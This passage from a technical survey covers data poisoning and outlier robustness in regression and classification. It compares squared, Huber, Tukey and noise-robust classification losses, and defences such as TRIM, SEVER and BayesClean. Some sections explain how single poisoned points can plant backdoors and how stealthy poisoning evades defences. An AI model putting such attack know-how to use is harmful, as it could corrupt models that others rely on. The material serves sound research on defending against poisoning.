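When the loss derivative is unbounded, a single poisoned target can move a network's weights arbitrarily far in the first update. For example, with halved squared loss averaged over 20 points, a step size of 0.01 and a last-layer feature of 1 at the poisoned point, a target of −1,000,000 moves the output weight by about 500 in one step, and a larger target moves it further.

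With clipping, no single step can do this. Werner argues that the outlier pushes the output weights by a constant amount in every epoch, so they diverge over endless training. This is essentially right if training clips the average gradient, because clipping then slows training without changing the fit it approaches. In the twenty-point example, the vertical outlier (1, −1000) moved the least-squares slope from 1 to −46.67. If each step changes the slope by at most 0.01, that shift takes at least 4,767 steps. An attacker can move the final slope as far as they like by giving the outlier a more extreme target.

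The proposition also covers losses with a bounded derivative, such as Huber loss, but it is too strong for them because its argument leaves out the pull of the clean points. For example, the two-unit ReLU network can be trained on ten points at (1, 1) and ten at (−1, −1), with one of the targets at x = 1 changed to −1000. Under Huber loss with a threshold of 1, the altered point pulls b, the slope for positive inputs, down with a strength of 1, and the nine others at x = 1 pull it up with a total strength of 9 × (1 − b). If training starts from the clean fit and takes small steps, b settles at 0.89, and it would do so for any more extreme target.

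Werner's conclusion does hold for a network flexible enough to interpolate, if training brings its loss to zero. The network must then pass through the altered target, and because bounded weights can't produce arbitrarily large outputs, the weights must grow with the target. But the size of the weights doesn't measure how much harm the network does at other inputs, since a narrow spike at one input also counts as a breakdown.

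Werner rules out early stopping on purpose. If each step has a limited length, the weights are finite after any finite number of steps, so a definition that allowed early stopping would call every clipped network robust. Even a network that stopped at its starting weights, having learned nothing, would count as perfectly robust. The exclusion is reasonable for comparing methods but less so for describing the networks people use, since early stopping is typical in practice, according to *Fit without fear*. In the example above, the slope after 100 clipped steps is no lower than 0, which is bad but far from −46.67. Limiting the step length also slows the approach to a good fit when the starting weights are poor.

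Trimming raises the breakdown point. Werner shows that if each epoch discards a fixed number of the largest gradients and averages the rest, breakdown takes one more outlier than the number discarded. If 25 of 100 examples are discarded, it takes 26 outliers. Trimming by loss gives the same result for squared loss, but the two kinds of trimming can differ for other losses. Under Tukey loss, for example, an extreme outlier has one of the largest losses but a gradient of zero, so trimming by gradient keeps it, which does no harm.

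The guarantee assumes that the attacker cannot change the data once training starts. Werner points out that an attacker who could watch the predictions and revise the targets during training might keep the poisoned points among the best-fitted half, and heavy trimming would then throw away the clean points.

The theory is less complete for altered inputs. One extreme input can break the network if the error signal reaching the first layer shrinks more slowly than the input grows, and whether this happens depends on the starting weights. A ReLU unit with a negative weight outputs zero for a huge positive input, so the input has no effect on it, but training on other points may later turn that weight positive. Werner leaves the general question to simulations.

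### When squared loss and cross-entropy agree

In a model large enough to interpolate, the difference between the losses can disappear by the end of training. For a linear classifier with more features than examples, gradient descent on squared loss, started from zero, finds the smallest coefficients that give every point a margin of exactly 1. Under logistic loss, the coefficients grow without bound, but their direction approaches that of the hard-margin support vector machine, which has the smallest coefficients that give every point a margin of at least 1. The squared-loss solution is the same as the support vector machine whenever the support vector machine gives every point a margin of exactly 1.

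A two-point example shows when this happens. A clean point at (1, 0) has the label +1, and a remote point lies at (6, 8).

| Label of the remote point | Coefficients under squared loss | Direction under logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | (1, −0.625) | (1, 0) |
| −1 | (1, −0.875) | (1, −0.875) |

If the clean point alone would give the remote point a positive score, then +1 is the correct label, and a remote point with that label is a good leverage point. Squared loss reduces its margin from 6 to 1, while logistic loss leaves the margin unchanged. With the wrong label, both losses produce the same classifier. The bounded derivative of logistic loss does not protect against the wrong label, because training continues until the model has fitted it.

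Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, prove that agreement is typical when there are enough features. For n examples with independent standard Gaussian features, more than 10n × log n + n − 1 features suffice, with a probability of at least 1 − 2/n. For 100 examples, that means at least 4,705 features and a probability of at least 98%. A second, stricter condition covers features of unequal variance and holds for all possible labellings at once, including labels that an attacker picks after seeing the inputs. It doesn't cover inputs that the attacker picks, because the proof needs all the inputs to be Gaussian.

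The reason is that random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the similarity between any two examples is small compared with an example's similarity to itself. The model can therefore fit each example along its own direction. Low similarity between points also makes the effect of a Gaussian kernel local. When the points are far enough apart that one bad point does not affect the fit at the others, the choice between these losses hardly matters to the final fit.

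*General Loss Functions Lead to (Approximate) Interpolation in High Dimensions* (Lai and Muthukumar, 2023) extends the comparison to other convex losses. Exact agreement with squared loss is typical only of losses with an exponential tail, such as the logistic and exponential losses. For losses that decay more slowly as the margin grows, the direction of the coefficients is only close to that of the squared-loss solution, and the gap shrinks as the ratio of features to examples grows.

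So the loss still matters when the model can't interpolate, as in the low-dimensional fits where one point at x = 20 reduced logistic regression's slope by 61%. It also matters when training stops early or a penalty constrains the model, because training then ends before the examples' pulls have had their full effect. With slowly fading losses, weights on the examples also affect the fit. Under one family of these losses that Lai and Muthukumar study, giving a group of examples 16 times the weight makes the model fit them as if their labels were twice as large. Raising the weight of a rare group in this way also raises the weight of any poison in it. In regression, by contrast, an interpolating model fits even an extreme target under any loss that is lowest at a residual of zero, if training finds that fit.

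The apparent damage also depends on how it is measured. Muthukumar and colleagues show that the same interpolating solution can classify new points almost perfectly while its numerical predictions are hardly better than predicting zero. The coefficients on the true signal shrink, so the predictions are much too small but mostly have the right sign.

These theorems are about linear models and do not automatically extend to networks. A wide network trained on squared loss behaves like a linear model in g(x). Plenk and colleagues explain that it stops doing so under cross-entropy with hard labels and no penalty, because a perfect fit requires infinite scores and the parameters move too far. Adding a penalty, or label smoothing, which gives every class a small positive target probability, restores the linear behavior. But either one also stops the scores from growing without limit, and the agreement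 between the losses depends on that growth.

### Backdoors from a single point

A poisoned point x₀ whose direction in feature space is not shared by the clean data can help an attacker without harming clean predictions. If K(x, x₀) is close to zero for every clean input x and large for inputs that carry a trigger, then fitting x₀ creates a backdoor.

Peinemann and colleagues prove that one poisoned point can be enough for an attack to succeed on linear classifiers trained with hinge loss, linear regression with squared loss and ReLU networks with squared loss. Earlier proofs for a single point assumed that the attacker knew all the training data or their exact distribution, and proofs for less informed attackers needed more points. In the new proofs, the attacker knows a bound on the size of the inputs, the number of examples, the model, the training method and the range of the outputs.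 For linear regression, the attacker can also query the trained model. For networks, the attacker also knows how fast the output can change near the poisoned point.

The poisoned point has an ordinary label or target, so the attack depends on leverage alone. The point lies far out in a random direction. In high dimensions, such a direction is nearly perpendicular to all the clean data, so the clean data do little to constrain the fit along it.

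When the target is confined to the normal range, the usual ranking of the losses reverses. Hinge loss gives the poisoned point its full weight in the gradient until its margin reaches 1, whereas under squared loss the point's weight is its error, which shrinks as the model learns the point. Peinemann and colleagues therefore need a slightly stronger poisoned point for squared loss than for hinge loss.

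If the clean data don't vary at all in the chosen direction, as with a pixel that is always black, a linear model with the backdoor gives exactly the same predictions on clean inputs as one without it. This holds even if the poison has changed a least-squares coefficient a good deal. In general, the model's risk on clean data is at most 1/(1 − 1/n) times its risk on the poisoned distribution, or 0.1% more for n = 1,000 examples. This bound guarantees a low risk on clean data only if the risk on the poisoned distribution is also low.

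The network theorem requires stronger conditions. The layers must be very wide, training may change the weights only a limited amount, and the units must have no bias terms, so that doubling an input doubles the output. The last condition lets the attacker enlarge the trigger until it outweighs the rest of the input, so a triggered input may look nothing like a normal one.

Peinemann and colleagues state that they did not study whether defences could detect the attack, which is a large omission for a result about leverage. The required length of the poisoned point grows with the size of the training set in the general theorem for linear models, so a simple limit on the size of inputs might exclude it. But the required length doesn't depend on the number of examples if the point lies in an unused direction, so the same limit might not exclude it. They also report that the attack succeeded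 on real data sets with much shorter points than those used in the theory.

### Trigger strength

A stronger trigger in training does not always make a stronger backdoor. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) studies linear classifiers with a ridge penalty on two Gaussian classes. The attacker adds a trigger to a fraction of the examples from one class and gives them the other label. The trigger's strength can vary in training but is fixed at test time, as it would be for a sticker of a given size on a road sign.

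Under squared loss, they find that the coefficient in the trigger direction has the form Aα/(B + Cα²), where α is the trigger strength in training and A, B and C don't depend on α. As α increases, the coefficient rises to a peak and then declines towards zero.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose 5% of the examples carry the trigger and are labelled +1, but the rest of the model gives each of them a score of −1. To fit these labels exactly, the trigger's contribution to the score, αc, must be 2. With everything else fixed, the trigger coefficient c minimises 0.05 × (2 − αc)² + 0.1 × c², where the last term represents the penalty and the clean data's natural variation in the trigger direction.

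| Trigger strength in training | Coefficient c | Residual left on poisoned points | Effect of a test trigger of strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 1.78 | 0.89 |
| 1.4 | 0.71 | 1.01 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

A test input with a score of −1 changes class only in the second row of the table. With a very strong training trigger, a tiny coefficient is enough to fit the poisoned points, just as a remote mislabelled point needed only a tiny slope in the one-coefficient classifiers. The effect of the attack by Peinemann and colleagues does not decline in this way, because its test trigger can grow along with the poisoned point. In the third row, a test trigger of strength 10 would have an effect of 1.96.

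The third column explains another of their results, that clean accuracy rises with trigger strength. Any residual that the trigger coefficient leaves on the poisoned points changes the other coefficients and weakens the genuine signal. This weakening alone would not change the sign of any score, but the coefficients also contain noise from the finite sample, which doesn't shrink in proportion to the signal, so accuracy falls. In their example with photographs, there were about a third as many features as examples, and this noise made up about 20% of the variance of the scores. With unlimited data, the effect on accuracy vanishes.

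Replacing squared loss with logistic loss changes little. The coefficient still peaks at a finite strength, and for large α it falls at least as fast as log(α)/α, compared with 1/α under squared loss. The theory assumes Gaussian data and linear scores, but Flynn and colleagues saw the same pattern in a deep network.

The most effective direction under squared loss is the one in which the clean data vary least. In the simplified calculation, less variation makes the last term smaller and c larger. A stronger ridge penalty enlarges that term and so lowers c. The earlier paper *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (Granziol and Flynn, 2025) confirms that the penalty reduces the coefficient in the trigger direction, but much less than a lower poison fraction does. The penalty can even raise the attack's success rate, because it also reduces the noise in all the other coefficients, leaving less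 to offset the trigger's effect.

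## Experiments on regression data

Experiments with numerical targets can vary the loss and the model separately. They can also cover datasets with hundreds or thousands of records and many inputs, where the exact calculations for twenty points give little guidance.

### Poison within the range of the data

In 2018, Jagielski and colleagues published what they describe as the first systematic study of poisoning in linear regression. They used three public data sets: warfarin doses for 5,700 patients, interest rates on 887,383 loans from the platform Lending Club, and the prices of 1,460 houses. They took 1,400 records from each and scaled the inputs and targets to between 0 and 1. The attacker could add points only within that range, at poison fractions from 4% to 20%, which ruled out extreme targets such as −1000.

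All four models tested (ordinary least squares, ridge, lasso and elastic net) use squared loss. In the worst case, poison multiplied the mean squared error by 155.7. With only 12% poison, a lasso model of house prices reached a mean squared error of 0.369. The square root is about 0.6, so a typical prediction missed by about 60% of the full range of prices. An attack adapted from classification, which changes only the inputs, reached only 0.054 with 20% poison. The stronger attack's control over the numerical targets probably explains part of this gap, but the two attacks also used different data to measure success.

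The loan data were harder to poison. With 20% poison, the best optimised attack on the lasso model reached an error of 0.038, against 0.027 for the adapted attack. A much faster attack, which draws points from an estimate of the data's distribution and pushes them to the edges of the range, did 11% better than the best optimised attack. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that the loan data are harder to poison because they do not lie close to any line even without poison.

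In the warfarin data, 20% poison changed the lasso model's predicted dose by at least 139% for half the patients and by at least 359% for a tenth.

They also tried Huber regression, which changes the loss but keeps the linear model. On the house prices, the attack multiplied ridge regression's error by 60, and Huber regression made it another 3.28 times worse. A likely explanation, which the experiment did not test, is that poisoned points inside the normal range need not have the large residuals that Huber loss guards against. Once these points have shifted the line, many of the largest residuals may belong to clean points, and Huber loss then reduces the influence of the clean points instead.

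Other defences also failed. RANSAC sometimes did worse than no defence. A method by Chen and colleagues, which has a proof of robustness, gave errors up to 63,087 times those of the undefended model. The proof assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and have thin tails, but the real data met neither assumption.

### How TRIM discards points

The defence that worked in these tests was TRIM, which the same paper introduced. It keeps squared loss but leaves some points out of the fit. The defender must first specify the number of clean points, n. TRIM fits the model to n points picked at random, computes the residuals of all the points, and refits the model to the n points with the smallest residuals. It repeats the last two steps until the loss on the kept points stops falling, which took a few dozen rounds at most.

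In most of the experiments, TRIM's error was within 1% of the error without poison. Huber regression's error was up to 1,295 times as large as TRIM's.

TRIM also has a guarantee, with a short proof for least squares. Suppose an attacker adds p points to n clean ones, and TRIM finds the n points and the coefficients with the lowest total squared error. The n clean points are one possible choice, so this total can't exceed that of the clean fit. At least n − p of the chosen points are clean, so their mean squared error is at most 1/(1 − p/n) times that of the clean fit. When 20% of all the points are poisoned, p/n is 0.25 and the factor is 1.33.

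The guarantee does not cover the clean points that TRIM discards, which in this case can be up to a quarter of all clean points. It also relies on the assumption that TRIM finds the best set of points to keep, but the search can stop at a worse one.

In the earlier example, ten clean points lie at (1, 1) and ten at (−1, −1). After one bad point is added, TRIM keeps 20 of the 21 points, so its random starting subset includes the bad point with probability 20/21.

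| Bad point | Slope of the first fit | Its residual | Clean residuals | Final slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1000) | −49.05 | 951 | 50 | 1 |
| (10, −10) | −0.68 | 3.19 | 1.68 | 1 |
| (100, −100) | −0.996 | 0.38 | 2.00 | −0.996 |

TRIM drops the first two bad points after one round. It keeps the third and drops a clean point instead, because the line passes close to the bad point. The twenty clean points would still be the best choice, with a total error of zero. Jagielski and colleagues limited every value to the range from 0 to 1, which rules out leverage this extreme, so their tests favoured TRIM in that respect.

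### How SEVER scores gradients

SEVER, a filter by Diakonikolas and colleagues, ranks points by their influence on the coefficients. It starts with an ordinary fit and computes each point's gradient, which under squared loss is proportional to the residual times the inputs. It then subtracts the average gradient and uses a singular value decomposition to find the direction in which the gradients vary most. Each point's score is the squared component of its centered gradient in that direction. SEVER discards the points with the highest scores, refits the model and repeats.

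This catches the point that TRIM misses. At a least-squares fit, the products of residual and input sum to zero over all points, so the product for a single bad point must equal in size the sum of the products for all twenty clean points. For (100, −100), the product has size 39.9, compared with 2.0 for each clean point. The score depends on the square of this product, so the bad point's score is 400 times that of each clean point. The same ratio holds for the other two bad points.

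The advantage shrinks as the number of bad points grows. With five identical bad points, each has a score only 16 times that of a clean point, and with ten the ratio is 4. In real data the clean gradients also differ from one another, which makes a group of bad points harder to pick out.

### Six losses on the same networks

TRIM and SEVER both keep squared loss. *Global quantitative robustness of regression feed-forward neural networks* compares different losses on the same network in a simulation. The six options are squared loss, Huber loss, Tukey loss, and squared loss with the worst-fitting 10%, 25% or 50% of points left out of each training step.

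Werner crossed these with two activation functions, two depths, four kinds of contamination, three poison fractions, three sizes of outlier, three data sizes and three target functions, with and without rescaled targets. That makes 15,552 configurations, with 100 data sets for each. (Clean data appear once for every combination of poison fraction and outlier size, so 12,096 of the configurations are distinct.)

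The shallow networks have two hidden layers of ten units, and the deep ones have ten hidden layers of five units. The contamination replaces 10%, 25% or 40% of the values with random numbers centred on 10, 100 or 1,000. It affects targets alone, all the inputs of the chosen examples, or single values scattered across inputs and targets. The test data are always clean.

In some settings with nonlinear target functions, the squared-loss networks had test losses more than six orders of magnitude above those of the robust networks. This gap depends heavily on the size of the outliers. For example, if the clean targets are close to zero and 40% of the training targets are close to 1,000, a squared-loss fit that can't separate the two groups predicts about 400, so its squared error on clean targets is about 160,000. If a robust fit has a squared error of 0.1, the ratio is about 1.6 million. With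 outliers close to 10, the ratio would be about 160.

The effect of input outliers depended on the activation function. In networks with a logistic activation function, which levels off for large inputs, input outliers usually raised the test loss only slightly, and in a few settings with rescaled targets they lowered it. In networks with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU that keeps growing, they caused large test losses and stopped many networks from converging. Neither activation function protected against target outliers. A bounded activation function can limit how much the model's gradient adds to a point's pull on the fit, but an extreme target acts through the loss derivative.

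The training method makes the differences between losses harder to interpret. Ordinary gradient steps exploded when outliers were large, so Werner used resilient backpropagation, which moves each weight according to the sign of its average gradient and ignores the gradient's size. A large outlier can't lengthen a step under this method, but it can reverse the step's direction. One extreme target is enough to do this under squared loss, while Huber loss limits each point's influence on the gradient, so a reversal takes a large group of outliers. The simulation is therefore weak evidence of how much damage squared loss would do with ordinary gradient steps.

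Using deeper networks did not make squared loss more robust to outliers. When the targets were not rescaled and the activation was logistic, deep networks trained with squared loss often converged more readily on contaminated data than on clean data, but their test losses were very large. Werner interprets this as overfitting, in which the networks nearly fit the outliers.

Leaving out half of the points at each step worked well under heavy contamination but sometimes gave poor fits on clean data. Leaving out 25% did not always protect against 25% contamination, perhaps partly because these networks take only a single step before choosing the points again, whereas TRIM refits the model fully each time. A single step can make the fit worse, so the loss on the kept points may not fall.

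Werner recommends replacing squared loss with Huber loss or a heavily trimmed squared loss. The results support this for random outliers. But even on clean data, squared loss was sometimes the worst choice, and some networks trained with it did not converge. Part of its disadvantage may therefore come from training difficulties rather than from the outliers.

### When Tukey loss stops training

Tukey loss was competitive with the best losses in some settings with contaminated targets. In others it failed in a way that the convergence counts do not show, even though it ignores points with large enough residuals and so should have suited extreme targets.

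In some of the hardest settings, with softplus activation and targets on their original scale, only the Tukey networks converged, after an average of one or two passes through the data. Their predictions had become so bad that every residual exceeded the cut-off, which made all the gradients zero and satisfied the convergence test. Zero gradients also kept the twenty-point line at a slope of −46.67 under Tukey loss.

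Rescaling the targets did not reliably help. In one setting with contaminated data, 76 of 100 Tukey networks converged with the original targets and only 9 with rescaled ones.

The fixed cut-off of 4.685 may explain much of this. Werner rescaled the targets to between 0 and 1, so a network with reasonable predictions has residuals of at most about 1. At a residual of 1, a point still has 91% of the pull under Tukey loss that it has under squared loss, so Tukey loss hardly suppresses outliers. On the original scale, the same cut-off can exclude every point when the starting predictions are poor. Huber loss had an advantage because Werner reset its threshold to the median residual at every iteration. The simulation is therefore good evidence against Tukey loss with a fixed cut-off in networks, but weaker evidence against Tukey loss with an adaptive cut-off.

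The reported averages include only networks that converged, so a loss function whose networks fail to converge in difficult cases can look better than it is. A Tukey network that stops after two passes counts as converged, so its large test loss is included in the average.

### Attacks that trade damage for stealth

Werner acknowledges that an outlier detector would probably find the most extreme of these points before training. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, study an attacker who wants to avoid detection. Their attacker maximises a weighted difference between the damage and the risk of detection, ignoring detection when the weight on damage is 1 and prioritising stealth when it is 0.1.

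The attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence. The experiments measure the risk against the clean fit. For a single poisoned point with residual r, the risk is proportional to (r² − σ²)², where σ is the standard deviation of the clean residuals. The risk is lowest when the point lies one standard deviation from the clean fit, where many ordinary points lie.

The four data sets cover loans, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of household appliances, and each has between 253 and 9,868 training examples. Poison fractions go up to 45%, whereas Jagielski and colleagues stopped at 20%. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that higher fractions are realistic when the data come from many identical sensors that share a weakness, because an attacker can then poison more points, each less conspicuous, with little extra effort.

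As expected, the stealthier attacks did less damage to undefended models, but they were much more effective against defences. The results are reported as defence gain, the percentage by which a defence lowers the test error. The gain is negative when the defence makes the model worse.

For linear models, Huber regression did poorly at every level of stealth on all the data sets except appliances. Even against the attack that ignored detection, some defences helped only when the poison fraction was low, for instance below 15%. When the attacker prioritised stealth, most defences had a negative gain, meaning that training on the poisoned data without them would have worked better.

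Some of these losses come from the experimental settings. Defences such as TRIM and SEVER take the number of points to discard as an input, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set it to 40% of the data at every poison fraction. With 10% poison, at least three quarters of the discarded points are clean. The negative gains therefore reflect both the failure to find stealthy poison and the harm from discarding far too much data. Real defenders would face a similar problem, since they rarely know the poison fraction.

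### Why residuals stop identifying poison

In a synthetic example, they gave TRIM the correct number of poisoned points, but it still began to miss some of them at a poison fraction of about 24%. They believe that this much poison shifts the line until the average error of the clean points approaches or exceeds that of the poisoned points.

A simplified version of their example shows the effect. The clean inputs are spread evenly from −5 to 5, and the targets follow y = 0.8x with noise of standard deviation 1.2. All the poisoned points are at (5, 1), 3 below the true line, and the fitted line must pass through the origin. The table gives the least-squares fit for a large data set, with the typical residual measured as the root mean square.

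| Poison fraction | Fitted slope | Typical clean residual | Poison residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.72 | 1.22 | 2.59 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 1.28 | 2.25 |
| 20% | 0.54 | 1.41 | 1.71 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 1.48 | 1.50 |
| 30% | 0.46 | 1.55 | 1.31 |

The two kinds of residual become equal at a poison fraction of about 25%. This crossing point depends on the distance of 3, so its closeness to 24% is partly a coincidence.

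Noise causes problems at even lower poison fractions. At a poison fraction of 20%, about 23% of the clean points have larger residuals than the poisoned points. If TRIM started from that fit and discarded 20% of the data, about 90% of the discarded points would be clean.

This failure doesn't require an extreme target or an input outside the normal range.

### What BayesClean changes

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose BayesClean, a defence that does not require the poison fraction to be known. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives each point a predicted value and a variance. The variance is the estimated noise variance plus a term for uncertainty in the coefficients. BayesClean discards points that lie too many standard deviations from their predicted values. When poison conflicts with the clean data, the estimated noise variance rises and the range of accepted values widens,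 so the number of discarded points can change with the data.

In the synthetic example, BayesClean filtered out poison at fractions where TRIM failed. On the real data, its gain was more stable than that of most other defences, and it usually outperformed them above a poison fraction of 20% to 30%. At low fractions and against conspicuous attacks, it did about as well as the others. DUTI, which relies on a small set of trusted clean examples, also did well except on the Boston data.

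BayesClean is not a gentle filter, though. In the experiments it discarded everything beyond a limit of 0.5 standard deviations. If the limit works as an interval around the predicted value, which is how the paper describes it, about 62% of clean points with normally distributed noise would fall outside. (The printed formula is different: it compares the absolute value of the target with that of the prediction plus half a standard deviation.)

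Removing all the poison may not be enough either. In the simplified example with 30% poison, an interval of 0.5 standard deviations extends about 0.74 on each side of the poisoned line and excludes every poisoned point. But the clean points left inside it are those closest to that line, so refitting to them raises the slope only from 0.46 to about 0.50, while the true slope is 0.8. A defence with trusted examples avoids this problem because it has a reference that the poison hasn't shifted.

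The attacks in these tests also targeted an undefended model, so the results show how well BayesClean works against stealthy attacks that weren't designed to evade it. An attacker who knew its rule could choose points that stay within its limits, and the experiments don't measure how much damage those points would do.

### Squared loss on lines and networks

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues repeated the loan and heart disease experiments with neural networks that have hidden layers of 32 and 8 units. On the loan data, which has 3,361 training examples, the neural network has 3,121 parameters and the linear model has 89. Both models minimise squared error, so the comparison changes the model but not the loss.

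Without a defence, the poisoned networks had larger test errors than the poisoned linear models. On the loan data, the defences also helped the networks less overall. Although BayesClean uses a linear model, it still found some of the poison in the networks' training data. However, negative gains remained common.

The comparison is not perfectly controlled. The attacker computed new poison for each model, so the models did not train on the same bad points. The linear models started at zero and took 30 or 40 gradient steps, while the networks took 90 or 100, so the linear fits may have stopped short of the exact least-squares solution. Stopping early can limit the effect of poison, as a ridge penalty does. Two data sets are also too few to show that networks are generally more vulnerable.

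Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that a network's flexibility protects it from poisoned numerical targets. Werner's simulation gives similar evidence for random outliers, since networks trained with squared loss could have enormous test errors. The simulation included no linear models, so it can't show whether a line would have done better or worse on the same data.

In these experiments, the effect of changing the loss depended on the kind of poison. Against extreme random targets, robust losses helped networks a great deal, as they helped lines in the exact calculations and in the tests of tilted regression. Against poison within the normal range, Huber regression often failed to help linear models and sometimes made them worse. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also list Huber among the defences for their networks, but they don't explain whether the networks minimised Huber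 loss, so it is unclear how much a change of loss would help a network against stealthy poison.

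## Experiments on classifiers

Most poisoning and noise experiments on classifiers study wrong labels, because a class label cannot take an extreme value. Several of these experiments keep the network the same and change only the loss.

### Losses with a constant total

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, looked for losses that tolerate wrong labels without any change to the data or the training method. Their condition is that the loss is symmetric, meaning that its sum over all possible labels is the same for every prediction.

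Mean absolute error is symmetric, meaning that its sum over all possible labels is the same for every prediction. The loss adds up the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the target, which is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. If the labelled class has probability p, the loss is 2 − 2p, so with ten classes the sum over labels is always 20 − 2 = 18. For squared error, the sum is 9 when the prediction is spread evenly over the classes and 18 when it puts all the probability on one class. For cross-entropy, the sum has no upper limit, because a confident prediction has a very large loss for each of the other nine labels.

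Suppose 40% of the labels are wrong, spread evenly over the nine other classes. Under mean absolute error, a prediction whose loss against the true label is L then has an expected loss of

0.6 × L + (0.4/9) × (18 − L) = 0.8 + 0.556 × L

The noise shrinks and shifts the loss, but the model with the lowest expected loss stays the same. With ten classes this is true at any noise rate below 90%.

Ghosh and colleagues extend the theorem to noise rates that vary between inputs and to noise that favours particular wrong classes. Both extensions guarantee exact tolerance only if a model has zero loss on clean data and the true label remains more common than any single wrong one. An attacker who relabels every example in a small region violates the second condition in that region.

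The theorem also concerns the expected loss over the whole distribution. With unlimited data, a fully flexible model would cope with this noise under cross-entropy too, as the decision trees did in the boosting example. In a finite data set, each image usually appears once, with one label, so a network large enough to interpolate the data reaches zero mean absolute error only by fitting every wrong label, just as it would under cross-entropy. Any protection that absolute error gives such a network must therefore come from the course of training, because a network at the lowest training loss has fitted all the wrong labels.

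Ghosh and colleagues compared absolute error, squared error and cross-entropy on handwritten digits, the CIFAR-10 photographs and four text collections, using models that ranged from convolutional networks to a linear classifier. They report that symmetric losses were robust even to noise that favoured particular classes, where the requirement of zero loss on clean data may not hold.

### Why absolute error can underfit

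The table shows how strongly an example raises the score of its labelled class. The squared-error values are for the case where all the remaining probability lies on one other class. Generalised cross-entropy is a compromise between cross-entropy and absolute error.

| Loss | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Squared error on probabilities (halved) | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
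| Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Absolute error (halved) | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Absolute error is redescending here, although in regression its pull is constant. This is because the error is computed on probabilities, and when p is close to zero, even a large change in the score hardly changes p. For two classes, halved absolute error is the same as sigmoid loss. Squared error on probabilities is redescending for the same reason, whereas squared error on the raw scores has a pull that grows without limit. Squared loss can therefore be robust or fragile, depending on whether the network applies it to probabilities or to raw scores.

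Under absolute error, a mislabelled example has little effect on the fit if the network assigns its label a low probability p. But an untrained network assigns a low p to every label, so correctly labelled examples also have little effect at first. With 100 classes, p starts at about 0.01, and each example's effect is about a hundredth of what it would be under cross-entropy. With ten classes, it is about a tenth.

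In *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) measured how much worse a network trains with absolute error than with cross-entropy when the labels are clean. They trained a ResNet, a standard image network, on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Its best test accuracy with absolute error was 38.29% in 2,000 passes through the data, while with cross-entropy it reached 39.92% after seven passes. On CIFAR-10, absolute error also slowed training and reduced accuracy, but much less.

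Small gradients alone probably don't explain this. The networks used Adam, which rescales its steps by the recent size of the gradients, so uniformly small gradients would do little harm. But under absolute error the gradients are very uneven. An example with p = 0.5 has a gradient 25 times as large as one with p = 0.01, whereas under cross-entropy its gradient is half as large. Training therefore concentrates on examples the network has already half learned and neglects the rest, whether they are mislabelled or just difficult.

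### Compromises between the two losses

Zhang and Sabuncu proposed generalised cross-entropy, (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability the model gives the labelled class and q is between 0 and 1. The loss approaches cross-entropy as q approaches 0 and equals half the absolute error at q = 1. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. A loss is symmetric if its sum over all possible labels is constant. With ten classes and q = 0.7, this sum stays between 11.4 and 12.9, so generalised cross-entropy is nearly symmetric.

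In the tilted-loss experiment on CIFAR-10, generalised cross-entropy beat ordinary cross-entropy at every noise rate, with the largest gap at 80%, so changing only the loss can affect how well a fixed network performs. But at 80% noise, generalised cross-entropy was still far less accurate than training on only the correctly labelled examples.

Zhang and Sabuncu also tried a truncated version, whose loss is constant when p is below 0.5, so those examples have no effect. If used from the start, it would discard almost all the examples, because most probabilities begin well below 0.5. Tukey loss with a fixed cut-off had the same weakness in the regression networks. To avoid this, Zhang and Sabuncu alternate between choosing which examples to drop and training on the rest.

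Symmetric cross-entropy instead adds a multiple of absolute error to a multiple of cross-entropy. *Learning Sign Language Recognition under Label Noise* (2026) points out that this keeps cross-entropy as a separate term, whereas generalised cross-entropy replaces it. If cross-entropy has a weight of 0.1, the pull of a badly misclassified example never falls below about 0.1, while under generalised cross-entropy it falls to zero. Difficult examples therefore continue to influence the fit under symmetric cross-entropy, but so do wrongly labelled ones.

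Most later proposals are also mixtures. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) describes combining robust losses that underfit with losses like cross-entropy, and *Introducing Fractional Classification Loss for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) calls the balance between fast learning and resistance to noise a central theme of the field. There is little room to use a convex symmetric loss instead, since *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) shows that, under mild conditions, only one non-trivial multi-class loss is both convex and symmetric.

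The tests have become more realistic. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) compares more than a dozen losses, using the same network for every loss on a given data set. The tests include random noise, image-dependent label errors at rates of 20%, 40% and 60%, and real errors by human annotators. Ambiguous images are mislabeled more often, so the errors follow a pattern that a network can learn. These errors resemble an attacker's choices more than uniform noise does, but they were not chosen to do damage.

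### Targeted label changes under three losses

In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who cares about a single prediction and can change training labels but not inputs, such as a loan applicant who wants the trained model to approve one application. The attacker knows that the model is linear but doesn't know its loss function.

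They define robustness as the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits all the training labels and gives the target the attacker's preferred class. This definition does not involve a loss. Finding the exact number is NP-complete, so no known method can do it efficiently for every large data set, and their tool instead computes a lower and an upper bound. The upper bound does depend on a loss, because it comes from a trained classifier.

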